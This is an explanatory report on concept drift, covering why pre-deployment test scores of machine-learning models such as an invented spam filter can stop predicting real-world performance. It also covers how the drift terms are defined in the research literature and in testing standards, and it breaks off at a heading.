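# Concept drift: why a machine-learning system's test results can stop predicting its behaviour in use

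## What a test before deployment measures

Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between a machine-learning model's inputs and the outputs that count as correct for them. A bank's credit-risk model, a hospital's diagnostic model and an email provider's spam filter all learn that relation from past cases. Once in use, such a model usually keeps applying what it learned while customers, patients and spammers change their behaviour. Its answers can then get worse even though nobody has changed its code, and the results of even a careful test before release can no longer reflect its performance.

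### Training data and test data

Most models of this kind come from supervised learning. A developer collects pairs of an input (an email, say) and its correct answer (spam or legitimate), and a learning algorithm uses the pairs to find a rule for getting from the input to the answer. Hand (2006) explains in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* that the name comes from the idea of a supervisor who has supplied the answers in advance. A model that chooses among a fixed set of answers is a classifier. Other supervised models predict a number, such as next week's demand for milk, and the reasoning below applies to them too.

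The running example is a very simple, invented spam filter. Suppose an email provider has 10,000 messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate, and the algorithm can check only whether a message contains a link. The provider trains it on 8,000 of the messages. Of these, 40% contain a link. Among the messages with a link, 90% are spam, compared with 5% of those without. The algorithm therefore learns the rule that makes the fewest mistakes, which is to flag every message with a link and let the rest through. Real filters use far more than links, but they also get their rules from the labels that each kind of message received in the past.

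Training uses only 8,000 of the 10,000 messages because performance on the training messages shows very little about how the rule will do on new mail. A program that stored those 8,000 messages with their answers would get every one right but could not classify a message it had not stored. Testing the rule on the remaining 2,000 messages, the test set, shows how well it does on mail that played no part in producing it. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

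In practice, developers usually set aside a third portion of the data, the validation set. They train several candidate models, compare them on this set and adjust the settings of the best one. Its validation score is then unreliable evidence, because the best of many candidates was probably a little lucky on those particular messages. For this reason, *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026) keeps the test set separate from the training and validation sets. The syllabus is the basis of an examination for testers of AI systems run by the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB). Where data are scarce, it recommends setting aside a small test set and using the rest for cross-validation. The developer divides the rest into five or ten parts, trains on all but one, checks the model on the part left out, and repeats until each part has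 been left out once. The developer then tests the final model once on the test set.

Test data lose their value if they end up in the training data. This can easily happen with large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme that tests models on datasets their developers cannot see. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST is doing this because leaked test items inflate measured performance.

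### Ground truth and acceptance criteria

The correct answer attached to an input is also called its label or ground truth. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues define ground truth as information from direct observation and measurement that is "known to be real or true". For email, this usually means that a person has read the message and decided on its label. People who label thousands of messages will not always meet this demanding standard.

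Acceptance criteria are the performance levels that a system must reach for its owner to release it or keep it in use. In the ISTQB workflow, the stakeholders agree on them in the first step, before anyone has chosen an algorithm. The syllabus gives the examples of 95% accuracy for an image recognition system and 90% recall for a system that predicts software defects. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the cases sought, such as defects or spam, that the system finds.

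Out of 1,000 typical messages, the link filter produces these results:

| | Spam | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link: filter flags the message | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| No link: filter lets it through | 30 | 570 | 600 |

It is right about the 360 spam messages that it flags and the 570 legitimate ones that it lets through, so its accuracy is

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.36 + 0.57 = 0.93, or 93%.

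For comparison, a filter that never flagged anything would be right 61% of the time, because 610 of the 1,000 messages are legitimate. The link filter also catches 360 of the 390 spam messages, a recall of about 92%, but it flags 40 of the 610 legitimate messages, or nearly 7%. Given the same table of results, a provider that required at least 90% accuracy would release this filter, while one that allowed no more than 1% of legitimate mail to be lost would not.

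Errors in the labels distort all of these figures. Suppose the people who marked the test messages got 2% of them wrong at random. The filter would then appear to be right on about 91.3% of them (0.93 × 0.98 + 0.07 × 0.02), because a wrong label makes a correct answer look like a mistake much more often than it makes a mistake look correct. As Hand points out, the standard theory of classification assumes that the labels contain no errors. The calculations that follow make the same assumption, so that they deal with one difficulty at a time.

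### How precise the score is

So far the percentages have come from stipulation. A real provider does not know the filter's true accuracy and has to estimate it from the test set. Say the filter gets 1,860 of the 2,000 test messages right. That is 93%, but a different 2,000 messages from the same stream of mail might have given 1,849 or 1,872. The usual way to express this looseness is a 95% confidence interval. For a measured accuracy p on n test messages, its half-width, the margin of error, is approximately

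1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.93 and n = 2,000 this comes to 0.011, so the result is 93% ± 1.1 points, or roughly 91.9% to 94.1%. The 95% means that if the provider drew many test sets of this size from the same mail and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the filter's true accuracy. The whole interval is above a release criterion of 90%, but if the criterion is 92%, the measured score passes even though the test does not rule out a true accuracy slightly below 92%.

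Dussa-Zieger and colleagues want acceptance criteria in this statistical form from the start, and they rearrange the formula to find how many test cases a tester needs. A margin of ±4 points at 95% confidence takes 601 cases. Because the accuracy isn't known in advance, this figure cautiously assumes that p is one half, which gives the widest margin. Their stricter example, for safety-critical systems, is "99% reliability with 95% confidence", which takes 299 test cases without a failure. A system that worked only 99% of the time would pass 299 independent cases in a row with probability 0.99^299, just under 5%, so passing them all makes a reliability of 99% or less hard to believe.

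Halving the margin of error takes four times as many test messages. With 200,000 messages, the filter's margin would shrink to about a tenth of a percentage point. The formula also assumes that each message is drawn independently. If 300 of the 2,000 messages are copies of a single mailing, the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

The formula uses only the measured accuracy and the number of messages. The interval accounts for the chance that these 2,000 messages happened to be easier or harder than the mail from which the provider drew them, but not for later changes in that mail. If spammers stopped using links the week after the test, the interval would still be 91.9% to 94.1%. A test on 200,000 messages would give a narrower interval, but it would be wrong for the new mail too.

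*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, proposes a statistical model for benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare language models. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the work, the paper makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's fixed questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider uncertainty interval because it has to allow for which questions were selected. Some pairs of language models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

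The filter's accuracy on its own 2,000 test messages is known exactly, because the rule is fixed and it got 1,860 right. Its accuracy on the rest of the mail has to be estimated, so it is uncertain. But even generalized accuracy refers only to questions resembling those in the benchmark, and neither kind of interval measures whether next year's users will ask such questions.

### The assumption of an unchanged distribution

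The test messages come from a population with a particular distribution, meaning which cases can occur and how often each occurs. For the filter, the distribution has two parts. The first is P(x), the mix of inputs, where x is whatever the model receives. In this population, 40% of messages have a link and 60% do not. The second is P(y|x), read "the probability of y given x", where y is the correct answer. It is how often each answer is correct for each kind of input. Of the messages with a link, 90% are spam and 10% are legitimate; of those without one, 5% are spam and 95% are legitimate.

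In the accuracy calculation, 0.4 and 0.6 come from P(x), and 0.9 and 0.95 come from P(y|x). The filter contributes only its rule, which determines which entries of P(y|x) count as successes. The 93% therefore describes the filter together with a particular stream of mail, and the same rule may have a different accuracy on another stream.

A provider that reads the test score as a forecast is therefore assuming that operational data, the messages the filter receives in real use, come from the same distribution as the test data. Hand describes this assumption as intrinsic to the classical approach, in which researchers sometimes vary how they draw the sample but always assume that future cases come from the distributions underlying their existing data. He suspects that the assumption is "perhaps more often incorrect than correct" for the data used to build a classifier, but he is a statistician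 who drew many of his examples from consumer lending, and he is not reporting a count of failures. He also quotes Bruce Hoadley's warning that a test sample is supposed to represent the future population but is usually a random sample of the present one.

Hoadley's remark also explains why the test cannot expose the problem by itself. The provider split 10,000 messages at random into a training set and a test set, so the two differ only by chance. A random split is a good way to catch a model that has memorised its training data, but it cannot show how the model will handle mail sent after the provider gathered the messages. A published *Comment* on Hand's paper attributes this difficulty to prediction in general, not just to classifiers, and adds that choosing a model by cross-validation becomes too optimistic where populations drift.

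The ISTQB syllabus by Dussa-Zieger and colleagues makes this assumption a requirement. The data for training, tuning and testing "must be representative" of the data that the model will receive in operation. To check this before training begins, testers define the intended users and circumstances, assemble reference data that represent the expected operational data, and use statistical tests to compare the distributions. Before launch the system has no operational data of its own, so testers rely on domain experts, records from existing systems or similar applications, and benchmark datasets from trusted sources. The check can show that the test set resembles the best available estimate of future operational data, but that estimate depends on the people who made it and can become outdated.

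The same caution applies to the report at the end of testing. The syllabus gives the example of reporting that the model achieved an accuracy of 94% ± 4% at the 95% confidence level, and says this lets stakeholders understand "the range of expected operational performance". That is a fair reading if the distribution does not change. Otherwise, 90% to 98% is a range for the mail, patients or borrowers of the period that supplied the test data, and performance in use may fall outside it even if the testing contained no errors.

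After deployment, the operator regularly evaluates the model against its acceptance criteria, because the model's circumstances may change and its performance may drift from what its owner intended. If the model does badly, the operator may retrain it on new data and compare the new version with the old one. This evaluation would be largely unnecessary if representative data always stayed representative.

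## What concept drift is and how it differs from other changes

The four counts in the link filter's table of results, divided by 1,000, give the joint distribution P(x, y) of the mail behind the test: the frequency of each combination of input x and correct answer y, such as the 36% of messages that have a link and are spam. Drift is a change in this distribution over time. Between two times s and t there is drift if

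P_t(x, y) ≠ P_s(x, y).

For the filter, this means that at least two of the four numbers have moved, since they always add up to 100%.

### Concept drift, data drift and label shift

The joint distribution is the product of the mix of inputs and the relation between inputs and answers:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x).

For instance, if 40% of messages contain a link and 90% of those are spam, then 36% of all messages are spam with a link. If that 36% changes, at least one of the two factors must have changed. Data drift is a change in P(x), such as links becoming more or less common. Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), such as a message with a link becoming less likely to be spam. The two can occur separately or together.

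The joint distribution also splits the other way, into P(y) P(x|y), the share of each answer times the mix of inputs for that answer. Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. It suits cases where the answer causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. During an influenza epidemic, many more patients have influenza, but its symptoms are much the same as before.

Label shift overlaps with data drift and concept drift. Suppose spam rises from 39% to 60% of all mail, while the share of messages containing links stays at about 92% for spam and 7% for legitimate mail. Links then appear in 58% of all messages, up from 40%, which is data drift. The proportion of spam also rises from 90% to over 95% among messages with links, and from 5% to 11% among those without, which is concept drift. P(y|x) would stay the same only if the input fully determined the label. The increase in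 spam is therefore simpler to describe as a change in P(y) with P(x|y) fixed than as changes in both P(x) and P(y|x).

### How the term came to have several meanings

The term goes back to the 1980s. Schlimmer and Granger used it in the subtitle of a 1986 paper, *Beyond Incremental Processing: Tracking Concept Drift*. Their *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*, from the same year, described STAGGER, a program that learned categories such as "rain" and "no rain" one example at a time. Most earlier work had assumed that such categories are stable. Schlimmer and Granger pointed out that a fox has to revise its picture of prey when the rabbit's coat turns brown in summer and loses the brown in winter, and that the usual signs of rain may stop working after a volcanic eruption. They also saw that a single failed prediction may be either noise or the beginning of drift.

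Ten years later, in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, Widmer and Kubat proposed hidden context as a cause. The right answer often depends on circumstances outside the model's inputs, and when those circumstances change, the concept can change too. For example, "mild weather" means different things in Siberia and Central Africa. Their programs learned only from a window of recent examples, but the later versions also stored old concept descriptions in case an old context came back.

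Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, listed six names for much the same idea, among them "changing environments" and "fracture points". They also found that researchers had defined "covariate shift" in incompatible ways, since most definitions required P(y|x) to stay the same but one paper required it to change. They recommended "dataset shift" for any difference between the data a model learns from and the data it is later used on. This term covers more than drift, because a model trained on a biased sample has a dataset shift at launch, before anything in the world has changed.

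*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes real concept drift, a change in P(y|x), from virtual drift, a change in P(x). Its example is a reader of property news who wants an apartment, so articles on dwelling houses are relevant and articles on holiday homes are not. If a new editor changes the writing style, the inputs change but the reader's interests do not. If a crisis brings more articles on dwelling houses, relevant articles become more common. Once the reader has bought a home and starts planning a holiday, articles on dwelling houses become irrelevant and those on holiday homes become relevant. Only this last change is real concept drift. Researchers had used "virtual" inconsistently, some for changes that move the best decision boundary and others for changes that do not affect the concept.

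The earliest work treated a concept as a category with a definition. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) object in *Characterizing Concept Drift* that if a concept is a function from inputs to answers, two identical inputs cannot have different answers. That would rule out even the link filter, because messages with a link are usually spam but sometimes are not. Researchers therefore now define concepts by probabilities, in two ways. The broad definition treats the concept as the whole joint distribution, so any drift is concept drift. Webb and colleagues use this definition, as do Khan and Sadaoui (2026) in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*. Under the narrow definition, only a change in P(y|x) counts.

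The narrow sense is more useful for judging a test because it separates a change in how often the model receives each kind of case from a change in the right answer to such a case. This report uses "concept drift" in that sense from here on, although software testers use the term even more broadly, to include changes in what users and regulations require. The names in the literature correspond roughly as follows.

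| Term | What changes | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Data drift | The mix of inputs | Covariate shift, covariate drift, virtual drift |
| Concept drift | How often each answer is correct for a given input | Real concept drift, concept shift, class drift |
| Label shift | How common each answer is, while the inputs typical of each answer stay the same | Prior probability shift |

The match is only rough. Webb and colleagues, for example, list "prior probability shift" as another name for a change in P(y|x). Even with the definitions, it can be hard to tell which kind of drift a real event is. Khan and Sadaoui use credit card fraud as an example of simultaneous drift. They count customers' new holiday spending habits as real drift and fraudsters' new tactics as virtual drift. The reverse seems at least as natural, since new spending habits change the mix of transactions and new tactics change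 which transactions are likely to be fraudulent.

### Four changes to the spam filter's mail

Suppose the provider releases the filter and doesn't change it, so it keeps flagging every message with a link. Four things might then happen to the mail.

| | Messages with a link | Spam among those with a link | Spam among those without | Spam in all mail | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the time of the test | 40% | 90% | 5% | 39% | 93% |
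| (a) Links spread | 60% | 90% | 5% | 56% | 92% |
| (b) Spam moves to plain text | 40% | 60% | 25% | 39% | 69% |
| (c) Newsletters replace spam | 40% | 55% | 5% | 25% | 79% |
| (d) Links become rarer and less suspicious | 20% | 80% | 5% | 20% | 92% |

When links spread to 60% of messages (a), a link is still as strong a sign of spam as before, so this is data drift alone. Accuracy falls by one point, to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.92, because the filter was always a little worse at messages with links and there are now more of them. The filter now also flags 60 of every 440 legitimate messages, nearly 14%, about twice the earlier share.

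Data drift can do much more damage to other models. In *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning with Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) tested eight kinds of model on eleven standard datasets, eight of them synthetic. They artificially changed the mix of inputs, the labels or both. Changing only the mix significantly lowered accuracy for every model on every dataset, except for two linear models on one synthetic dataset, where the result was inconclusive. Because the shifts were artificial, the experiment doesn't show how often data drift has this effect in practice.

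They also construct an extreme case. A model receives two numbers, and the correct answer is "yes" when both have the same sign. In the first period the first number is always negative, so the answer is "yes" when the second is negative. In the second period the first number is always positive, so the answer is "yes" when the second is positive. The relation between inputs and answers never changes, yet a model that can only separate "yes" from "no" with a straight line has to reverse its answers. A more flexible model could learn both halves, but only if it were trained on examples of both. The link filter does not have this problem because it has just two possible inputs and its training data contained thousands of each.

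In case (b), spammers write more plain text while legitimate senders use more links. Spam falls to 60% of messages with a link and rises to 25% of those without. Accuracy drops to 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.69, the lowest of the four cases. But links still appear in 40% of the mail, the filter still flags 40% of it, and spam is still 39% of it. A provider that counts links and flags would see no change, and even an accurate figure for total spam would not reveal the problem. To detect it, the provider has to find out which messages were spam and compare them with the ones the filter flagged.

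The newsletters (c) affect only messages with links. Spam falls to 55% of these, and the filter's accuracy is 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.79. Webb and colleagues call a change confined to some of the inputs subconcept drift, and their example is a new form of fraud that appears while older forms continue. Retraining on the same feature would not help, because spam is still the majority among messages with a link and the minority among the rest, so the algorithm would produce the same rule. The same is true of the move to plain text. In both cases, links now distinguish spam from other messages less well, and the provider needs another input, such as the sender's history.

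Retraining starts to help when the majority of messages with a link, or of those without one, changes from spam to legitimate or the reverse. If spam fell to 45% of messages with a link, the old rule of blocking them all would be right 75% of the time, while letting everything through would be right 79% of the time. The best rule can also change while the old rule's accuracy stays the same. Suppose links fall to 10% of messages, only 30% of those are spam, and none of the plain-text messages are. The filter's accuracy is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.93, exactly as in the test, but switching it off would raise accuracy to 97%.

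Hinder and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Whether retraining will help can be reliably inferred from a change in a trained model's error only if the lowest achievable error has stayed the same and the learning algorithm finds nearly the best model when it has enough data. The first condition fails for the newsletters because the lowest error possible with this feature has risen from 7% to 21%.

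When links become both rarer and less suspicious (d), accuracy is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.92, only one percentage point below the test accuracy. If the mix had stayed the same, the concept drift would have cut accuracy to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.89. The data drift hides most of the loss because the filter now receives fewer of the messages it has become worse at classifying. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish this case from the spread of links, but recall can, because the filter now catches only 160 of every 200 spam messages, or 80%, down from 92%.

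Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention such combined changes only for completeness, because they consider them rarer than the others and currently impossible to solve. Their claim about rarity is doubtful. When spammers stop using links because filters catch them, they change both the mix of inputs and how strongly a link indicates spam. Gama and colleagues also accept that all types of drift may occur at the same time.

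The size of a change in the mail is a poor guide to the damage. Webb and colleagues, who complain that most accounts of drift are purely qualitative, define its magnitude as the distance between the joint distributions at the start and the end, and they leave the choice of distance open. A simple one is half the sum of the absolute changes in the four joint frequencies. It gives the share of mail that has moved from one combination of input and answer to another:

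| | Share of mail that has moved | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Links spread | 20% | 1 point |
| (b) Spam moves to plain text | 24% | 24 points |
| (c) Newsletters replace spam | 14% | 14 points |
| (d) Links become rarer and less suspicious | 20% | 1 point |

The smallest of the four shifts causes a 14-point drop, while two larger ones cause a drop of only one point each. It therefore helps to measure P(x) and P(y|x) separately as well, as Webb and colleagues also suggest. Where a model has many inputs, measuring them one by one may not be enough either, since the relation between two variables can change even if neither changes on its own. For this reason, Webb, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Concept Drift*, plot drift in two electricity prices both individually and jointly.

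### The course of drift over time

Researchers usually distinguish four types of drift, including sudden and incremental drift. In sudden drift, one distribution replaces another at once. Khan and Sadaoui give the example of consumer behaviour at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In incremental drift, the distribution passes through many intermediate states. Gama and colleagues give the example of a sensor that slowly wears out and becomes less accurate.

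In gradual drift, the old and new distributions coexist for a while, and the new one accounts for a growing share of the data. Chips in credit cards are an example. Webb and colleagues explain that the chips changed the kinds of fraud criminals could commit, and that the new kinds became more common as more customers received new cards. In recurring drift, an earlier distribution returns, as holiday spending patterns do every year.

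For the filter, suppose the share of spam among messages with a link falls from 90% to 60%. In sudden drift, this happens overnight. In incremental drift, the share passes through 89%, 88% and so on. In gradual drift, some days have the old 90% and others the new 60%, and the new days become more frequent. A provider that looks only at monthly averages cannot tell incremental drift from gradual drift, because a month with equal numbers of old and new days averages about 75% even though no single day had that share.

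This may be one reason researchers disagree about the terms. Some treat incremental drift as a form of gradual drift. Webb and colleagues use "gradual" only for drift that never moves far in a short time, "probabilistic" for a mixture of the old and new distributions, and "incremental" for any steady progress from the old to the new. They count the chip cards as incremental. By their definitions, a drift can be gradual, probabilistic and incremental at once.

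The magnitude of a drift is the difference between its start and end points, while its path length adds up all the movement along the way. If the share of messages with a link that are spam falls from 90% to 60% and returns to 90% within a year, the magnitude from one January to the next is zero, but the path length is 60 percentage points. An operator who repeated the test every January would get the same good result each time and miss the bad months in between.

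### Borderline cases

The definition at the start compares two moments, but a provider only has messages that arrived over some period. One sample of a month's mail can therefore show drift when another sample of the same mail does not. If spam is heavier at night, a sample taken every hour includes variation that a sample taken every day at noon misses. *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (Hinder, Artelt and Hammer, 2019) avoids this problem by treating the time of arrival as a random variable too, which makes drift a property of the process that produces the mail instead of one sample from it.

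Their definition has a convenient equivalent, which Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) call one of the key findings of *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*. If every message is stamped with its date, there is drift exactly when date and message are statistically dependent, so that knowing one reveals something about the other. The condition for concept drift is stricter, because the date must reveal something about the correct answer even when the input is already known. When links become more common, the date helps to predict whether a message has a link. Once that is known, the date doesn't further help to predict whether the message is spam, so there is no concept drift. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) builds on the same equivalence. The equivalence works less well for time series such as daily temperatures, where each value depends on the previous ones anyway, and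 *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (2023) discusses why drift is hard to define there.

#### A variable that nobody recorded

Suppose the provider has private and business customers, and the filter does not receive the account type. Spam makes up 95% of the messages with links that go to private accounts, but only 45% of those that go to business accounts, where colleagues and suppliers often send links. At the time of the test, 90% of messages with links went to private accounts, so spam made up 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90 of all messages with links. Then the provider wins many business customers, and the share going to private accounts falls to 30%. Spam now makes up 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.60 of all messages with links.

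Senders treat each kind of account as they did before, and only the mix of customers has changed. But P(spam | link) has fallen from 90% to 60%, so this filter faces concept drift. For a filter that also received the account type, the same event would be data drift, because the probability of spam given both a link and an account type has not changed. That filter would have learned at the outset to let messages with links through to business accounts. On the new mix, it would classify 67% of messages with links correctly, compared with 60% for the filter without the account type. Whether an event is concept drift or data drift therefore depends partly on what information the model receives. The provider could not tell from links and labels alone whether senders had changed their behaviour or only the mix of customers had changed.

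Widmer and Kubat describe a real case of this kind, a system that learned to move work from overloaded computers in a cluster to idle ones. Its only inputs were the lengths of various queues, but whether a given queue length indicated overload also depended on the workload, including how often programs used the disk and how much memory they needed. Workloads changed and similar ones could return, so the system faced recurring concept drift. Adding a few measurements of the workload to its inputs might have turned this into data drift.

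#### Seasons

Researchers disagree about whether seasonal change counts as concept drift. Webb and colleagues treat the four seasons as cyclical drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022), by contrast, restricts concept drift to unforeseeable changes and describes hotter summers and cooler winters as "just part of the concept". Gama and colleagues fall between the two, generally assuming that drift is unpredictable but allowing that people sometimes know of a change in advance.

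Under the definition in terms of probabilities, a predictable change can still be concept drift. If messages with links are mostly shop newsletters in December and mostly spam in June, P(y|x) differs between the two months, even if this happens every year. The restriction to unforeseeable change makes more sense as advice to developers. A developer who can predict a change can give the model the month as an input, and the relation between the inputs, including the month, and the answer may then be the same every year. The number of messages with links would still rise and fall, but that is data drift. Adding the month works only if the training data include a December, and a model tested on mail from March to September could receive its first December mail after release.

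#### A single odd case

Under the original distribution, one in ten messages with links is legitimate, so a single legitimate one is not drift. Even three in a row are unremarkable, because the probability is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, and this should happen about four times among 4,000 messages with links. A good definition therefore does not remove the ambiguity that Schlimmer and Granger noticed. Drift is defined as a change in probabilities, which an operator can only infer from cases, using statistical methods, with more or less confidence.

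A short run of cases from a different distribution, which Webb and colleagues call a blip, falls between a single odd case and lasting drift. Their example is Cyber Monday, the day of online discounts after Thanksgiving, when a shop's sales look unlike those of most other days. Researchers have disagreed about whether a blip counts as drift. By the definition it does, since the distribution was different for a day, and Hinder and colleagues exclude only differences so brief that no case arrives during them. But acting on a blip is often unwise. A shop that retrained its model on Monday's sales and did not restore the old version would have a worse model on Tuesday.

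#### An update to the model

Finally, the mail may stay the same while the filter changes. Suppose the company that supplies the filter makes it more cautious, so that it flags only half of the messages with links, chosen at random. It is then right about half of the messages with links, and overall accuracy falls to 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.77. This harms users more than many kinds of drift would, but P(x, y) is unchanged, so there is no drift of any kind. The old test result is out of date because it measured a different filter. Rerunning the old test on the new version would reveal the loss, whereas after concept drift the unchanged filter would get 93% on the old messages again. Suppliers of large language models sometimes update them without notice, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a change in the model from concept drift.

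Whether a change counts as drift also depends on which components are treated as part of the model. Suppose the supplier leaves the rule alone but replaces the component that looks for links, and the new component misses shortened web addresses. The rule then receives different inputs for the same mail. Fewer messages are recorded as having a link, and more of those recorded as having none are spam. If the model is the rule alone, this is both data drift and concept drift. The same is true when a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration, which Gama and colleagues give as an example of sudden drift. If the model is the whole product, from the arriving message to the flag, the new component is a change of model, and the provider can detect it by rerunning the stored test messages through the complete system.

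## When the requirement changes

A model can become wrong while its inputs and code stay the same, because people now want different answers from it. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 messages are unsolicited job offers without a link. The email provider used to count them as legitimate, but after many complaints it decides that they are spam. The link filter still lets them through, so its accuracy immediately drops from 93% to 88%. This is a requirement change, a change in people's standards or in the rules for what counts as a correct or acceptable output. A requirement change can also raise accuracy. If the provider had instead reclassified newsletters as spam, and 30 of the 40 legitimate messages that the filter flags were newsletters, its accuracy would have risen to 96%.

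Sometimes the acceptance criteria change but the labels stay the same. For example, an email provider might stop requiring 90% accuracy and instead limit how much legitimate mail is lost. The old test is still valid, so the provider only has to check the existing results against the new criterion. Changing the labels is a bigger problem because it makes the test itself out of date.

### Redefined labels

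In November 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the threshold for hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80 millimetres of mercury. A reading of 135/85, previously below the threshold, now counted as hypertension. The new definition raised the share of US adults with the condition from about 32% to about 46%, with no change in their blood pressure. The European cardiology societies kept 140/90 in their 2018 guideline, so a model that diagnoses hypertension on both continents needs a different set of correct answers for each.

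In February 2016, an international group of specialists replaced the criteria for sepsis. Doctors had previously diagnosed it when a patient had a suspected infection and at least two of four signs of inflammation, based on temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cells. The new definition required organ dysfunction, measured as a rise of at least two points on a score that covers six organ systems. Some patients with a fever and a racing heart stopped counting as cases, while some with failing organs but few signs of inflammation started to count. Retraining alone could not update a model that received only the four old signs, because those signs do not determine whether a patient meets the new definition. Medicare, the US public insurer, kept the older approach for its hospital quality measure, so a single hospital could need to identify cases under both definitions.

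In content moderation, a company can reverse the correct label for a post by announcing a new rule. In October 2020 Facebook began to prohibit posts that deny or distort the Holocaust. It had previously allowed these posts, so a classifier trained on moderators' earlier decisions would have learned to leave them up.

### A perfect model under a new limit

Suppose a hospital has trained a model to identify hypertension using past diagnoses, with blood pressure readings among the inputs, and the model has learned the old limit exactly. Of 1,000 test patients, 300 are above the old limit, 140 are between the two limits and 560 are below both. The model flags the 300 and makes no mistakes under the old limit. Under the new limit, 440 patients have hypertension, but the model still flags only 300 of them. Its accuracy is now (300 + 560)/1,000 = 86%, and its recall is 300/440, or 68%.

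The hospital will not see this if it reruns the stored test, because the stored labels follow the old limit too. The outdated labels also penalise a model that has been corrected:

| | Accuracy against the old labels | Accuracy against the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model that applies the old limit | 100% | 86% |
| Model that applies the new limit | 86% | 100% |

If the hospital required 90% accuracy and did not update its test set, it would keep the outdated model and reject the correct one, because the correct one would appear to raise 140 false alarms.

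Statistics on the inputs won't help either, because the same patients arrive with the same readings and the model still flags 30% of them. The 2026 syllabus by Dussa-Zieger and colleagues describes a "static" form of drift testing, which compares the distributions of inputs and predictions with earlier ones and would find no difference here. The "dynamic" form compares the model's output with the current ground truth, taken from users' feedback. That works only if the users have adopted the new limit. If the doctors who supply the feedback still go by 140/90, the model will continue to score 100%. If they switch one by one, its score will fall from 100% to 86% over some months, and a change made on a single day will look like gradual drift. Reading the guideline is the dependable way to detect the change, so regular monitoring has to include a review of the requirements.

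### How testers define concept drift

Software testers disagree about whether such an event is concept drift, and the 2026 syllabus defines the term in two ways that give different results. The section on drift testing defines it as a change in the relation between the input data and the correct output. Its example of a typical case is a new financial regulation that turns a type of transaction from low-risk into high-risk, which is a requirement change. The glossary defines concept drift as a change in a model's "perceived functional performance", caused by changes in user expectations, behaviour and the operational environment.

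The first definition describes a cause, while the second, from the glossary, describes an effect that somebody has noticed. When the hypertension guideline appeared, the correct output for some patients changed, so the first definition applied at once. The second did not apply until a user realised that the model was missing patients. It can also apply when no correct answer has changed. For example, users of a translation program may try a better competitor and become dissatisfied with a translation they used to accept. Their expectations have changed, so they perceive worse performance even if a professional translator would grade the output as before. The glossary definition may also cover ordinary data drift, since a change in users' behaviour can lower performance by altering the mix of inputs. Examination candidates have to remember the glossary definition and also explain drift testing,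 which uses the first.

The glossary wording is older than the section. The first edition, *Certified Tester AI Testing (CT-AI) Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Henschelchen and colleagues, 2021), had nearly the same entry, with "perceived accuracy" instead of "perceived functional performance". Its main text described concept drift as a change in the operational environment without a corresponding change in the trained model, and listed marketing campaigns, the COVID-19 pandemic and "cultural, moral or societal changes" among the causes. The glossary had no separate entry for data drift. The 2026 edition added one and narrowed the description of concept drift in the main text, but left the broad definition in the glossary.

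The first edition also considers a system that meets its performance criteria but leaves its users unhappy with the results. One possible reason is that the developers chose the wrong criterion, such as high recall when users needed high precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct). Another is concept drift, for which it suggests testing the operational system more often. This advice is incomplete after a requirement change, because the hospital could repeat its old test every day and get 100% each time.

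A technical report on testing AI from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines "drift", also called "degradation" or "staleness", as changes in a model's behaviour over time (ISO/IEC, 2020). Taken literally, this definition excludes the hypertension model, whose behaviour has not changed. The report has no entry for concept drift. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (ISO/IEC, 2025) does define it, but as a change in the statistical properties of the input data that reduces performance. This is usually called data drift, and it excludes requirement changes.

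| Definition | What has to change | Is the new hypertension limit included? |
|---|---|---|
| Dussa-Zieger and colleagues, 2021 main text | The operational environment | Yes, if medical guidelines are part of the environment |
| Dussa-Zieger and colleagues, 2026 main text | The relation between input and correct output | Yes |
| Glossaries of both editions | Perceived accuracy or performance | Once users notice |
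| ISO/IEC, 2020, "drift" | The model's behaviour | No |
| ISO/IEC, 2025 | The input data, with a loss of performance | No |

A supplier who promises to "test for concept drift" could therefore meet the 2025 definition by monitoring the inputs, while a customer who knows the 2026 syllabus expects the supplier to check whether the correct answers have changed.

### Whether a requirement change is concept drift

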